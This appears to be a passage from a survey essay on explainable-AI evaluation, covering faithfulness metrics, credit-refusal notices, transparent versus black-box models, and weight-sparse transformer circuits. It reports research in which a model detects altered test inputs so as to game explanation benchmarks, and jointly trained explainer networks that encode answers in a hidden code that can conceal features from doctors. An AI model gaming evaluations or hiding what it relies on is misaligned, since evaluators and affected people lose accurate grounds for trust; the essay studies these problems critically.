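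Another approach, used in a test called ROAR (Hooker and colleagues, 2019), is to retrain the model on inputs with the features already removed, so that the test inputs resemble its training data. But the test then measures a different model. Suppose a bank's network uses monthly debt payments and ignores total debt, and the two nearly always rise together. If the bank deletes monthly payments and retrains, the new network can switch to total debt and lose almost no accuracy. The test would then suggest that monthly payments were unimportant, although the original network relied on them. *ERASER* avoids this problem by keeping the original model, but still tests it on inputs unlike its training data.

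A system can also be built to cheat by exploiting the unusual inputs these measures use. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds a detector that can tell intact texts from those with words removed, so the system can answer intact texts as before and behave differently on the others. On the medical-trial dataset, this raised comprehensiveness from 0.16 to 0.66 for LIME's explanations and from 0.05 to 0.65 for random ones. The model's F1 score, a measure of its accuracy on the task, stayed at 58.2 in both cases.

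With this trick, random highlights scored about four times as well as genuine explanations from LIME. Deletion tests may still help a researcher compare explanations of an ordinary model, but the results are weak evidence when they come from a developer who knew about the test and had a reason to do well on it.

### Unreliable measures or an incomplete question?

Some researchers have concluded from problems like these that the measures don't work. Shanklin and colleagues quote Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2025), who found that some of the measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Shanklin and colleagues also cite work questioning whether faithfulness is a sensible design goal for graph neural networks.

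They think "faithful" is an incompletely specified requirement. An explanation can be accurate or inaccurate only if it contains a definite claim, and a list of features alone doesn't contain one. The list could mean that the model needs these features or that these features are enough. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency tests the second, so it's no surprise that the results differ. On this view, one should ask which claim the reader will rely on, then choose the measure that tests it.

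They try this out on the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. A notice must give the "principal reasons" for the refusal, and these must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. Official guidance doesn't require any particular method for choosing them. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed starting from the profile of an approved applicant and switching its factors, one by one, to those of the refused applicant. The procedure averages each factor's effect on the predicted risk over every possible order of switching, and the notice names the factors with the largest averages. Shanklin and colleagues proved that this procedure ranks possible notices in the same order as a version of faithfulness correlation, which is a measure of fidelity.

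One choice is which approved applicant to use for comparison. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their method with a strong profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor, though they also discussed other profiles. Shanklin and colleagues argue for someone close to the borderline, because applicants should learn from the notice where they fell short of approval. One of the regulator's own examples similarly compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score.

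The treatment of factors that work together is harder to settle. In one example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points of risk (in log-odds), but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The averaging procedure gives 2 of the 4 points to each factor in the pair, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would remove all 4 points. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check that figure.

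Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case, but it fails when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes none of the penalty to either. This happened to *x*₁ and *x*₂ in the three-input model.

Shanklin and colleagues are probably right about the disagreements between measures. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency gave opposite answers in a model where one can calculate both exactly, so unreliable measurement can't be the cause. But specifying the claim doesn't remove artefacts or prevent cheating, so the critics' complaint still applies to those. If a lender settles all three choices and the score still varies a lot with the amount of blur, it needs a better test. If the scores are stable and two measures still conflict, a better test won't help, and the lender has to decide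 what its notices are for. The credit case suggests that the purpose of an explanation will often settle only some of the choices.

### What a high score leaves out

Even a good score on the right measure can mislead people about something else. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, looked at whether surrogates that match a network also predict the world well. The linearity score λ(*f*) measures how closely the best linear surrogate *g* can match a network *f*:

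λ(*f*) = 1 − E[(*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))²] / Var(*f*(*x*))

Var is the variance of the network's outputs. A score of 1 means the network behaves exactly like a linear model, and a score near 0 means the surrogate does no better than always predicting the network's average output.

On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the linearity score was 0.92, so the surrogate closely matched the network. When Eshbaugh compared the models' predictions with the actual costs, the network explained 87 per cent of the variation, a linear model trained directly on the costs explained 78 per cent, and the surrogate explained only 67 per cent. The directly trained linear model would therefore have been a better simple account of what drives insurance costs than the surrogate.

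The size of the last gap is odd. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits, and all the scores came from the same data, the surrogate could score lower than the other only if the network's errors followed a linear pattern. That pattern would have to account for 11 of the 13 percentage points that the network failed to explain, so a linear correction would raise the network's score to 98 per cent. It seems more likely that some of the gap comes from how Eshbaugh fitted or scored the models.

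The main point doesn't depend on that figure. In another experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80 per cent of the income range. The surrogate was equally faithful to the network in that range and among the top 10 per cent of incomes, with a linearity score of about 0.65 in both. But the surrogate's typical error in predicting prices was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle range and 0.086 smaller at the top. The fidelity score didn't show that the better predictor had changed, and it isn't supposed to, since it is calculated without the real prices.

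Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) found a gap between relevance error and fidelity error that matters more to someone reading an explanation of a single decision. Suppose a bank approves a loan and cites the applicant's income and low debts as the explanation. She will probably take this to mean that other people with the same income and debts would usually be approved too. If 2 per cent of them get a different answer, the explanation has a relevance error of 0.02. Fidelity error instead averages over nearby applicants, including many with different incomes and debts.

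For a linear explanation *w*, the two errors are

fidelity error = E[¼(*w*·*z* − *f*(*z*))²]

relevance error = E[¼(*f*(*z*) − *f*(*x*))² | *w*·*z* = *w*·*x*]

Here *z* is a randomly chosen input near *x*, and *w*·*z* is the explanation's prediction for it. The condition after the vertical bar restricts the average to inputs that the explanation can't distinguish from *x*.

Low fidelity error guarantees fairly low relevance error if the explanation is "anchored", meaning it matches the model's output exactly at *x*. With at most *k* features, relevance error is then no more than (1 + e^(−σ))^*k* times fidelity error, where a larger σ keeps the sampled inputs closer to *x*. For five features and σ = 1, the multiplier is about 4.8. Low relevance error does not guarantee low fidelity error, because an explanation can be right about every input that resembles *x* and badly wrong about the rest.

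Koriche and colleagues compared LIME, which doesn't anchor its explanations, with an anchored method on neural networks trained on 16 datasets, explaining ten predictions from each with five features. LIME had the lower fidelity error on 14 datasets, but its relevance error was higher on 15 and tied on the other. On the Nomao dataset, LIME's fidelity error was 0.190 against 0.227 for the anchored method, and its relevance error was 0.405 against 0.225. So the network gave a different answer for about 40 per cent of the inputs that LIME's explanation treated as equivalent to the one being explained.

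More samples didn't solve the problem. On the four datasets where the number of samples was varied, the anchored method did better on relevance with 100 samples than LIME did with 100,000. LIME was at some disadvantage, because it was run with its default settings and judged by a standard it wasn't designed for. The results also varied a lot from one prediction to another. But the experiment still shows that the explanation with the best average fit can be less accurate about cases like the reader's own.

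### Choosing the fidelity axis

This affects any graph that plots fidelity against simplicity. In the three-input model, one can work out the best explanation of each size, first by sufficiency and then by comprehensiveness.

| Features named | Best sufficiency (lower is better) | Explanation | Best comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none | 0 | none |
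| 1 | 0.4 | *x*₁ or *x*₂ | 0.4 | *x*₃ |
| 2 | 0 | *x*₃ with *x*₁ or *x*₂ | 0.6 | *x*₁ and *x*₂ |
| 3 | 0 | all | 1 | all |

Measured by sufficiency, an explanation that names two features is perfectly faithful, so leaving out the third simplifies the explanation without reducing fidelity. By comprehensiveness, however, leaving out the third feature reduces fidelity by as much as including the first increased it. The two measures' frontiers between simplicity and fidelity share only the trivial explanations that name no features or all of them, even though both frontiers are exact and describe the same model at the same input.

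A real trade-off curve can change in the same way if researchers replace average fit with relevance, deletion with blurring, or one comparison applicant with another. Researchers who publish such a curve should therefore say which claim their fidelity score tests and how they altered the inputs. They could also redraw the curve with a second measure, which takes little extra work once they have the explanations. If the bend moves or disappears, they can't safely treat it as a fact about the model.

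## Does building a transparent model cost performance?

The bank could avoid many of these disputes about fidelity by lending according to its one-page table of points, but the table might be less accurate than the network.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a "myth" that accurate models have to be hard to understand. Her claim is mainly about tabular data, in which each column has a natural meaning, such as age or income. She writes that deep networks and other complex models often do no better than a short list of if-then rules when such data is well prepared. She calls the simple models "interpretable", though transparency distinguishes them from the complex ones.

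Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The tool takes more than 130 inputs, and its formula is secret. She reports that three if-then rules based only on age and the number of past crimes are equally accurate. Having so many inputs also makes data-entry mistakes more likely. If clerks get 1 per cent of entries wrong, and the errors are independent, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

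Rudin also thinks the usual comparisons are unfair to simple models. DARPA, the US defence research agency, published a chart in which explainability falls as performance rises, but the chart wasn't based on data and its axes had no units. Tests on a fixed dataset also leave out what people learn by reading a model. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent. By reading the models, the team found errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and fixing these improved the predictions significantly. The team's most accurate models were sparse and had meaningful inputs.

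Like Rao, Rudin also argues that an explanation simpler than the model cannot be completely faithful to it. If the explanation agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong the other 10 per cent. An explanation can also match the model's outputs closely while relying on different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a linear model can use race to imitate a model that uses only age and criminal history.

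This argument works well against a surrogate meant to stand in for the whole model, but it doesn't rule out a perfectly faithful explanation of a single decision. Rudin's evidence on accuracy also comes largely from her own projects in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance. She had not found a high-stakes application that needed a black box, but she acknowledges that some may exist.

### The critique

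In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) agree with parts of this but think Rudin generalises too far. They focus on her most general argument, which is about the "Rashomon set", all the models that perform almost as well as the best one. If this set is large, she expects it to include at least one simple model. Crook and colleagues object that she gives no independent reason to think that the set is usually large, or that a large set will contain a simple model. Even a decision tree becomes unreadable if it is big enough. And even when a good simple model exists, it can be hard to find, since finding the best decision tree is NP-hard.

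They also argue that some data contain "hidden patterns", complicated combinations of inputs that simple models can't use. Nearly everyone can recognise a dog in a photograph, but decades of attempts to define the relevant features in terms of pixels gave poor results. Deep networks did much better by learning their own features, and the same happened with language. This is good evidence about images and text but little evidence about loan applications, where people have already chosen meaningful columns, so it limits Rudin's claim more than it contradicts it.

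Crook and colleagues think Rudin underrates the fidelity of explanation methods that use a network's internals. They point out that some heat-map methods pass a published sanity check that others fail. But passing such a check rules out only one kind of failure and doesn't show that a heat map is faithful to the network.

Crook and colleagues' most useful suggestion is to count development time. Rudin's method requires experts to keep reworking the data and the model, perhaps for months. A fair comparison would give another team the same amount of time to reverse-engineer a black box. Crook and colleagues therefore propose a three-way trade-off between performance, explainability and time, in which more time can improve the other two. Their chart is idealised and, like DARPA's, contains no measurements.

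Babic and Cohen (2023) take a position between the two in their law review article *Algorithmic Explainability*. They share Rudin's distrust of post-hoc explanation, which they call "fool's gold", but they expect transparent models to be less accurate in some cases, including in medicine. They would rather have people face that loss of accuracy openly.

### Why the cost can be positive, zero or negative

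In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) use learning theory to show how all three outcomes can arise. They suppose that someone has sorted the candidate models into readable and unreadable ones without looking at the training data, which lets them avoid defining interpretability. They then compare a learner that may choose any candidate with one limited to the readable models. Each learner picks the available model that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data.

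A chosen model's error rate on new cases has two parts:

error = approximation error + estimation error

Approximation error is the error rate of the best model available to the learning algorithm. Estimation error is the extra error from choosing a different model because it fits the training data better. Restricting the algorithm to readable models cannot reduce approximation error, because the unrestricted algorithm could already choose the best readable model. But it can reduce estimation error, because a smaller set of models is less likely to include one that fits the training data well only by chance.

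Suppose the best possible network would misjudge 8 per cent of the bank's borrowers and the best possible table of points would misjudge 10 per cent. With 1,000 past loans to learn from, let the estimation error be 5 points for the network and 1 point for the table. If both shrink with the square root of the number of loans, the results are:

| Past loans | Network's error | Table's error | Effect of requiring the table |
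|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 + 5 = 13% | 10 + 1 = 11% | Improves accuracy |
| 4,000 | 8 + 2.5 = 10.5% | 10 + 0.5 = 10.5% | None |
| 100,000 | 8 + 0.5 = 8.5% | 10 + 0.1 = 10.1% | Reduces accuracy |

The square root comes from a standard guarantee that, for a set of yes-or-no models, estimation error is at most roughly proportional to √(*d*/*m*). Here *m* is the number of training cases and *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the models can label in every possible way. Restricting the set of models never increases *d*.

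Since this is only an upper limit, a small lender can't assume that the simple model will perform better. Crook and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that neural networks often don't overfit even when they have more parameters than training cases. Dziugaite and colleagues add that if some unrestricted model is nearly perfect, its estimation error may shrink faster, in proportion to 1/*m*, which could cancel the simpler model's advantage.

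Readable models can also take more computing time to find. The rule "(A and B) or (C and D) or (E and F)" always gives the same answer as a list of eight conditions that must all hold, such as "A or C or E" and "A or C or F", but the short version is easier to read. Short rules of this kind are hard to learn, because no efficient algorithm can always find a good one unless RP = NP, an equality between two classes of problems that most theorists doubt. The long kind is easy to learn, although 10 inputs allow 8,000 possible three-part conditions, and the amount of data required grows much faster with the number of inputs than for short rules. This supports Crook and colleagues' point about time, because a good readable model can exist and still be impractical to find.

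### Accuracy on tabular data

The bank can't work out from theory which row of the table it is in, so it has to compare models on real data. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues did this for two public-policy problems in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022). They used 1,044 records of Portuguese students to predict who would fail, so that a school could offer extra tutoring to up to a quarter of the students. They also used 21,613 house sales in King County, Washington, to predict which houses would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect up to a quarter of the houses.

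They trained three black boxes that each combine many decision trees, including a random forest and XGBoost. Their four transparent models were a single decision tree and three kinds of linear model. They used no deep networks, but XGBoost is still a strong comparison. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), boosted trees such as XGBoost generally outperform deep networks on tabular data.

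The table gives the best score for each type. Precision and recall here concern only the quarter of cases that each model ranks highest.

| Measure | Students: black box | Students: transparent | Houses: black box | Houses: transparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Precision in the top quarter | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Recall in the top quarter | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

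The 7-point gap in precision for houses is thin evidence for Bell and colleagues' conclusion that black boxes do better when resources are limited. The gap comes entirely from XGBoost, since the other two black boxes scored 0.77 and 0.78, no better than the decision tree. Bell and colleagues also define precision as the share of a model's positive predictions in the top quarter that are correct, so a model can raise its precision by making fewer positive predictions. The gap in recall, the share of all expensive houses that appear in the top quarter, is only 3 points.

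The student results may also understate the difference between models. Two inputs, absences and past failures, included information from the year whose result the models had to predict. Bell and colleagues rightly argue that this helped both types of model, but making the task easier can hide differences between them.

Newer work has focused on transparent models that are more flexible than a points table. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, so a graph can show how each input changes the score. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), EBMs were competitive with random forests and XGBoost on several standard datasets, including one on heart disease.

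A model that adds up a separate curve for each input performs worse when inputs matter in combination. Suppose a loan is risky if exactly one of two conditions holds. No scoring system that gives separate points for each condition can be right about all four cases. An extra term for the pair would fix this, but terms that involve many inputs are much harder for people to read. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* finds that additive models lose performance on data dominated by interactions among many inputs.

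*Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) tests NAMformer, a model that shows the effect of each input on its own as a readable curve but uses a neural network to handle interactions between inputs. It performed about as well as a comparable black-box network and better than the other interpretable models in the test. Because NAMformer is only partly transparent, this result doesn't show that a fully readable model would have done as well.

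*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared sixteen interpretable methods with one another on 216 real datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were best at predicting quantities. Methods that explicitly try to keep the model small took much longer to train, and the paper's term for this is an "interpretability tax". On tabular data, then, Rudin is right that the loss of accuracy is often small, but a transparent model may still take the bank longer to develop and train.

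### Whether people understood the transparent models

Rudin's supporters and opponents usually assume that people understand transparent models better. Bell and colleagues tested this with 168 people who worked in school education and 168 who worked in real estate. Each person used one transparent model, either a decision tree or a linear model, and one black box, a random forest. For both models, people saw which inputs mattered most overall. For the transparent model, they also saw the tree diagram or the linear formula. For the black box, only some people saw an additional explanation, a SHAP chart, which uses Shapley values to divide a prediction among the inputs.

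The participants predicted the model's answer for a particular student or house, named the input most important to the model overall, and rated how well they understood the model and how confusing it was.

Transparent models and black boxes did not differ significantly on either task in either setting (*p* ranged from 0.087 to 0.296). People rated the transparent models as significantly more confusing in both the student setting (*p* = 0.004) and the house setting (*p* < 0.001). Bell and colleagues write in their discussion that there was no difference on any of the four measures, which conflicts with their own statistics on confusion.

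People were worst at naming the most important input when they used the decision tree. Many picked the input at the top of the diagram, even though the instructions had told them how important each input was. People who reported being confused did much worse at predicting the model's answers, except when they had the black box with no extra explanation, so Bell and colleagues suspect that extra information overloaded some users.

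The study doesn't show that the two types of model are equally easy to understand, because a test can fail to detect a real difference. Some participants misread the question about importance and named the input that mattered most for the individual case. Participants may also have predicted some answers by common sense, such as guessing that a student with poor grades would fail. They spent only about nine or ten minutes on the whole survey, while an auditor with an afternoon could trace every branch of the tree. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that transparency guarantees interpretability.

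### Forcing a language model's weights to zero

Crook and colleagues expect simple models to fail at language, among other areas. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make a language model more transparent while still using a neural network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained models in which most weights are zero. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, class this as one of several ways to make models interpretable by design.

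A transformer, the usual design for language models, predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of text. At each token it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, whose positions are called channels. Neurons read from and write to these channels, while attention heads copy information between tokens. In an ordinary, or "dense", transformer, almost every weight is non-zero, so each neuron is connected to almost every channel. Concepts also seem to be spread across many neurons, which makes it hard to say what any one neuron does.

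Gao and colleagues trained a small transformer on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the others to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually lowered the number of non-zero weights, or L0, to a target. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was non-zero. Each neuron had only a few connections, which discouraged the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

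The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks to test how readable the models were. Each task gives the model some code and two possible next tokens. For example, the model may have to choose between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string, or work out whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it. The search deletes nodes, which are individual neurons or the points where the network reads and writes channels, by fixing their values at the average over the training data. The search was designed to keep both the number of nodes and the errors on the task low. The circuit must reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86 per cent on a typical example.

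The interpretability score is the geometric mean, over the 20 tasks, of the number of edges left in the circuit. An edge is a non-zero weight that connects two nodes. In Lipton's terms, the score concerns the model's transparency, since it measures how much of the network itself a person would have to read.

### Measuring the frontier

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted the training text equally well. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller, and this held when they changed the target loss.

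They also measured the trade-off between capability and interpretability. With the total number of weights held constant, setting more of them to zero gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the network improved the trade-off, so a larger model could have smaller circuits at the same level of capability. When they spread the same number of non-zero weights over a wider network, both capability and interpretability improved. Each neuron then had fewer connections, and training had more freedom to choose where to put them.

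This frontier has a measured quantity on each axis and a setting that moves a model along it, whereas DARPA's chart has neither. It also shows that the performance lost to transparency depends on how large a network one has the resources to build, so speaking of a single trade-off can be misleading.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar capability. Gao and colleagues think better methods could reduce this, but they don't expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones or to reach the capability of the best models. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the method's developers calls the extra computation a "terrible cost" and describes the need to train a special model as a downside. The bank might lose a percentage point of accuracy by choosing a transparent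 model for tabular data, but a transparent language model needs so much more computing power that it is useful mainly for research.

The models are also small. Gao and colleagues have not been able to scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. More complicated behaviour might need enormous circuits or have no simple description.

### Reading a circuit

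A small circuit isn't necessarily one that people can understand, so Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of three circuits, which they chose because they looked simple. The clearest one closes strings. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps:

1. Near the start of the network, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
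2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The model then predicts the matching mark.

The main components of this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 that the circuit uses. Gao and colleagues therefore think someone might have worked out what the circuit does without knowing the task in advance.

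They ran two checks on their circuits in general. When they fixed everything outside a circuit at its average value, the model could still do the task, so the circuit was sufficient. When they deleted only the circuit, performance fell sharply, so the circuit was also necessary. These checks resemble sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but they remove parts of the network instead of parts of the input.

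Another circuit provides stronger evidence, because it led to a new prediction. It computes a list's nesting depth by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all preceding tokens. If this is right, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar capability. But this circuit is harder to isolate. Its main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and some smaller components that the description leaves out add another 1,217.

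Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and a dense model's at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single mark after a double one. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. These two cases show that a readable signal in the sparse model can correspond to something in the dense one, but they don't show that the two models compute their answers the same way.

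### Small circuits can be unfaithful

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, in which the circuit had to produce "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, instead of "he" and "she". The model had no reason to have learned this, but the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. So the search can assemble a circuit for something the model doesn't do, although it needs more nodes.

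Other circuits reached the right answers by a different method from the full model's. In one task, the model reads a sentence such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" and has to continue it with "him" to match the first name. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite pronoun to the one that matches the second name. Of the 77 searches that reached the target loss, many found only this shortcut, which fails completely when both people have the same gender. In those cases, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it could not have been relying on the shortcut.

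This weakens the evidence for the 16-fold difference, because the size of a circuit matters only if the model uses it. Testing whether the circuit can do the task doesn't show that the model uses it, since the search selects circuits that can do the task. However, Drori set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues fixed them at their averages. In hindsight, Drori thinks using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with around 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. Drori criticizes the search rather than sparse training, and recommends repeating the comparison with a search that also rewards fidelity.

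### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study single weights instead of searching for circuits. They set one non-zero weight to zero and record where in a large body of text the model's predictions change. A language model then writes a short program that describes those places. One such program picks out the words "import" and "from" in Python code.

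To test the description, they remove the weight everywhere and then restore it only where the program says it matters. Recovery is the share of the damage that this repairs. They also restore it only in all the other places, and call the share repaired the inverse. The score is

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

If removing a weight raises the model's loss by 0.0010, and restoring it in the described places cuts the increase to 0.0001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else instead cuts the increase only to 0.0008, the inverse is 0.2 and the score is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if the score is at least 0.75 and the description covers no more than half of the text. The second condition rules out descriptions broad enough to succeed for any weight.

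The strictest version of the test requires a description to work reliably across ten new samples of text. The table shows the percentage of each model's non-zero weights that pass.

| Model | Text used to write the description | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, from Drori | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, from Drori | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
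| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The two models from Drori give the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and training text. Under the strictest test, the sparse model's share of interpretable weights is about six times the dense model's, but it is less than twice as large when tested on the text used to write the descriptions. The looser test therefore makes the dense model look much more interpretable than it is. The percentages can differ by up to about 30 points depending on which language model writes the descriptions, but the order of the four models stays the same.

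These results support the claim that sparse training makes a network more transparent, and they don't depend on the search that Drori criticised. Even in the best model, though, at least 85 per cent of the non-zero weights fail the strictest test. Some of these weights may have a clear role that the descriptions can't express, because the programs use only nearby tokens and rarely more than two or three of them. A weight that passes is still only partly explained, because we may know that it matters at the word "import" without knowing what the network uses it for there.

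## What did the direct attempts to score interpretability against fidelity find?

Gao and colleagues measured how a model's transparency trades off against its capability. Other researchers have tried to score both interpretability and fidelity directly for the same system. Most of this work dates from around 2020 and used small image classifiers or tabular data. The researchers used the same two terms for quite different quantities, so it matters what each of them measured.

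### Rules for single neurons

In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) kept a network fixed and varied only the size of the explanation, as the bank did with its decision trees. Their main networks were convolutional, meaning the early layers scan a picture in small patches. They explained one neuron at a time with an M-of-N rule, under which the neuron is active if at least *M* of *N* conditions on its inputs hold. A condition might be that one input is above a threshold.

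The error *E* is the share of test inputs on which the rule is wrong about the neuron. The complexity *C* depends on how long the rule becomes when one writes it out with only "and" and "or". For example, "at least 2 of A, B and C" becomes "(A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C)", which has a length of 6. *C* is the logarithm of this length, scaled so that the longest possible rule scores 1. A search then picks the rule with the lowest value of

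*E* + β*C*

where a larger β favours shorter rules.

Increasing β produced three rules for a neuron that takes 25 pixels from pictures of clothing as input. The lengths and complexity scores below follow from the formula.

| Rule | Length | Complexity | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 13 conditions | 6,435 | 0.49 | 2.5% |
| 3 of 4 conditions | 12 | 0.14 | 4.3% |
| 1 condition | 1 | 0 | 13% |

Odense and d'Avila Garcez report these errors as 0.025, 0.043 and 0.13 per cent, but their accuracy figures suggest that the errors are fractions. Of these three rules, the longest is best under the formula when β is below about 0.05, and the shortest is best when β is above about 0.63.

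In a network that reads handwritten digits, the final layer was easy to explain. Raising β from 0 to 0.1 cut the average complexity of its rules from 0.7 to 0.06, while their accuracy fell only from 99.6 to 98.7 per cent. The layer before it was much harder to explain, and even the most complicated rules left a substantial error. When the researchers first trained the earlier layers as an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and restores them without using labels, the hidden layers became easier to explain. However, no rule, however complex, was then accurate for the final layer.

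These curves are only approximate frontiers, because the search considers few of the possible rules. On a small network trained to rate cars, CORELS, a slower and more exhaustive method, found rules that were 93.4 per cent accurate at a complexity of 0.124, while the M-of-N search reached 90.3 per cent at 0.131. This difference is larger than the entire drop from simplifying the rules for the digit network's final layer, though Odense and d'Avila Garcez call such differences marginal.

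The complexity score is also a doubtful measure of the effort a reader needs. The rule "any 5 of these 13" is easy to read but counts as 6,435 items, while "all 13 of these 13" counts as only 13. The conditions in later layers also refer to neurons whose meaning is unexplained, so a reader might learn from a short, accurate rule only that the digit is a 7 when two of three unexplained neurons are active.

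### Scores that reward repeating the answer

*Hide-and-Seek* defines interpretability as the share of the input that a system hides. Its example is an eleven-word review, "Although the food wasn't bad, we didn't have a good time." A model that points to every positive or negative word hides 6 of the 11 words and scores 54.5 per cent. One that points only to the negative words hides 8 and scores 72.7 per cent, and one that points to just the two most important words hides 9 and scores 81.8 per cent. By this measure, a model that pointed only to "good" would hide 10 and score 90.9 per cent, although it would give readers the wrong idea of the review.

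Its fidelity score is the share of performance kept, so a fall in accuracy from 60 to 50 per cent scores 83.3 per cent. The method trains two networks together. A "hider" chooses which pixels to cover, and a "seeker" classifies what is left. They minimise

α × classification error + (1 − α) × number of visible pixels

Training starts with α at 1 and lowers it whenever the classification error stops improving, so the hider gradually covers more of the picture.

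On handwritten digits, the best run hid 98.5 per cent of the pixels, leaving about 12 of 784 visible, and kept 98.8 per cent of the performance. On small photographs in 100 categories, the best run hid 95.5 per cent of the pixels and kept 92.5 per cent of the performance. The results varied a lot between runs, and some hiders covered everything or nothing. Still, *Hide-and-Seek* concludes that describing the relationship between interpretability and fidelity as a trade-off is "misleading".

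A less welcome explanation for these scores is that the two networks developed a code. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that this can happen when networks are trained together in this way. The network that chooses the pixels can recognise the digit itself and then reveal one pixel whose position stands for the answer, such as the seventh pixel for a 7. The other network only has to learn the code. The paper demonstrated this with an earlier method, L2X, which classified handwritten digits with 96 per cent accuracy from a single visible pixel.

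They also proved that, if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels, the best solution to this kind of training problem reveals at most one feature. For handwritten digits, a perfect code could therefore hide all but one of the 784 pixels, scoring 783/784 on interpretability, without losing accuracy. This would remove the trade-off, but the visible pixel would not explain why the picture looks like a 7.

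The code can also hide an important feature. Jethani and colleagues describe a hospital model that uses a blood test for heart damage to decide whether to rely on a heart scan or a chest X-ray. An explanation could show only the scan or the X-ray, and the second network could infer the blood test result from which one was shown. The patient's doctor would not learn that the model had used the blood test.

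Jethani and colleagues didn't test *Hide-and-Seek*, so its networks may not encode the answer in the choice of which features to leave visible. One warning sign is a run that hid 99.78 per cent of the input and still kept 43 per cent of the performance. To avoid the problem, Jethani and colleagues propose judging the visible features with a separate classifier, which can't have learned the code because it is trained on inputs with randomly chosen parts hidden.

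A measure from information theory has the same weakness. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020) considers explanations that first turn the input *X* into simpler features *Z*, for instance by replacing exact incomes with income bands. It scores both interpretability and fidelity with mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A low *I*(*X*, *Z*) means the features are simple, because they keep little detail. A high *I*(*Z*, *Y*) is supposed to mean they are faithful, because they still carry information about the model's answer *Y*.

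Part of the trade-off is then a theorem. Processing the input can't add information about the answer, so

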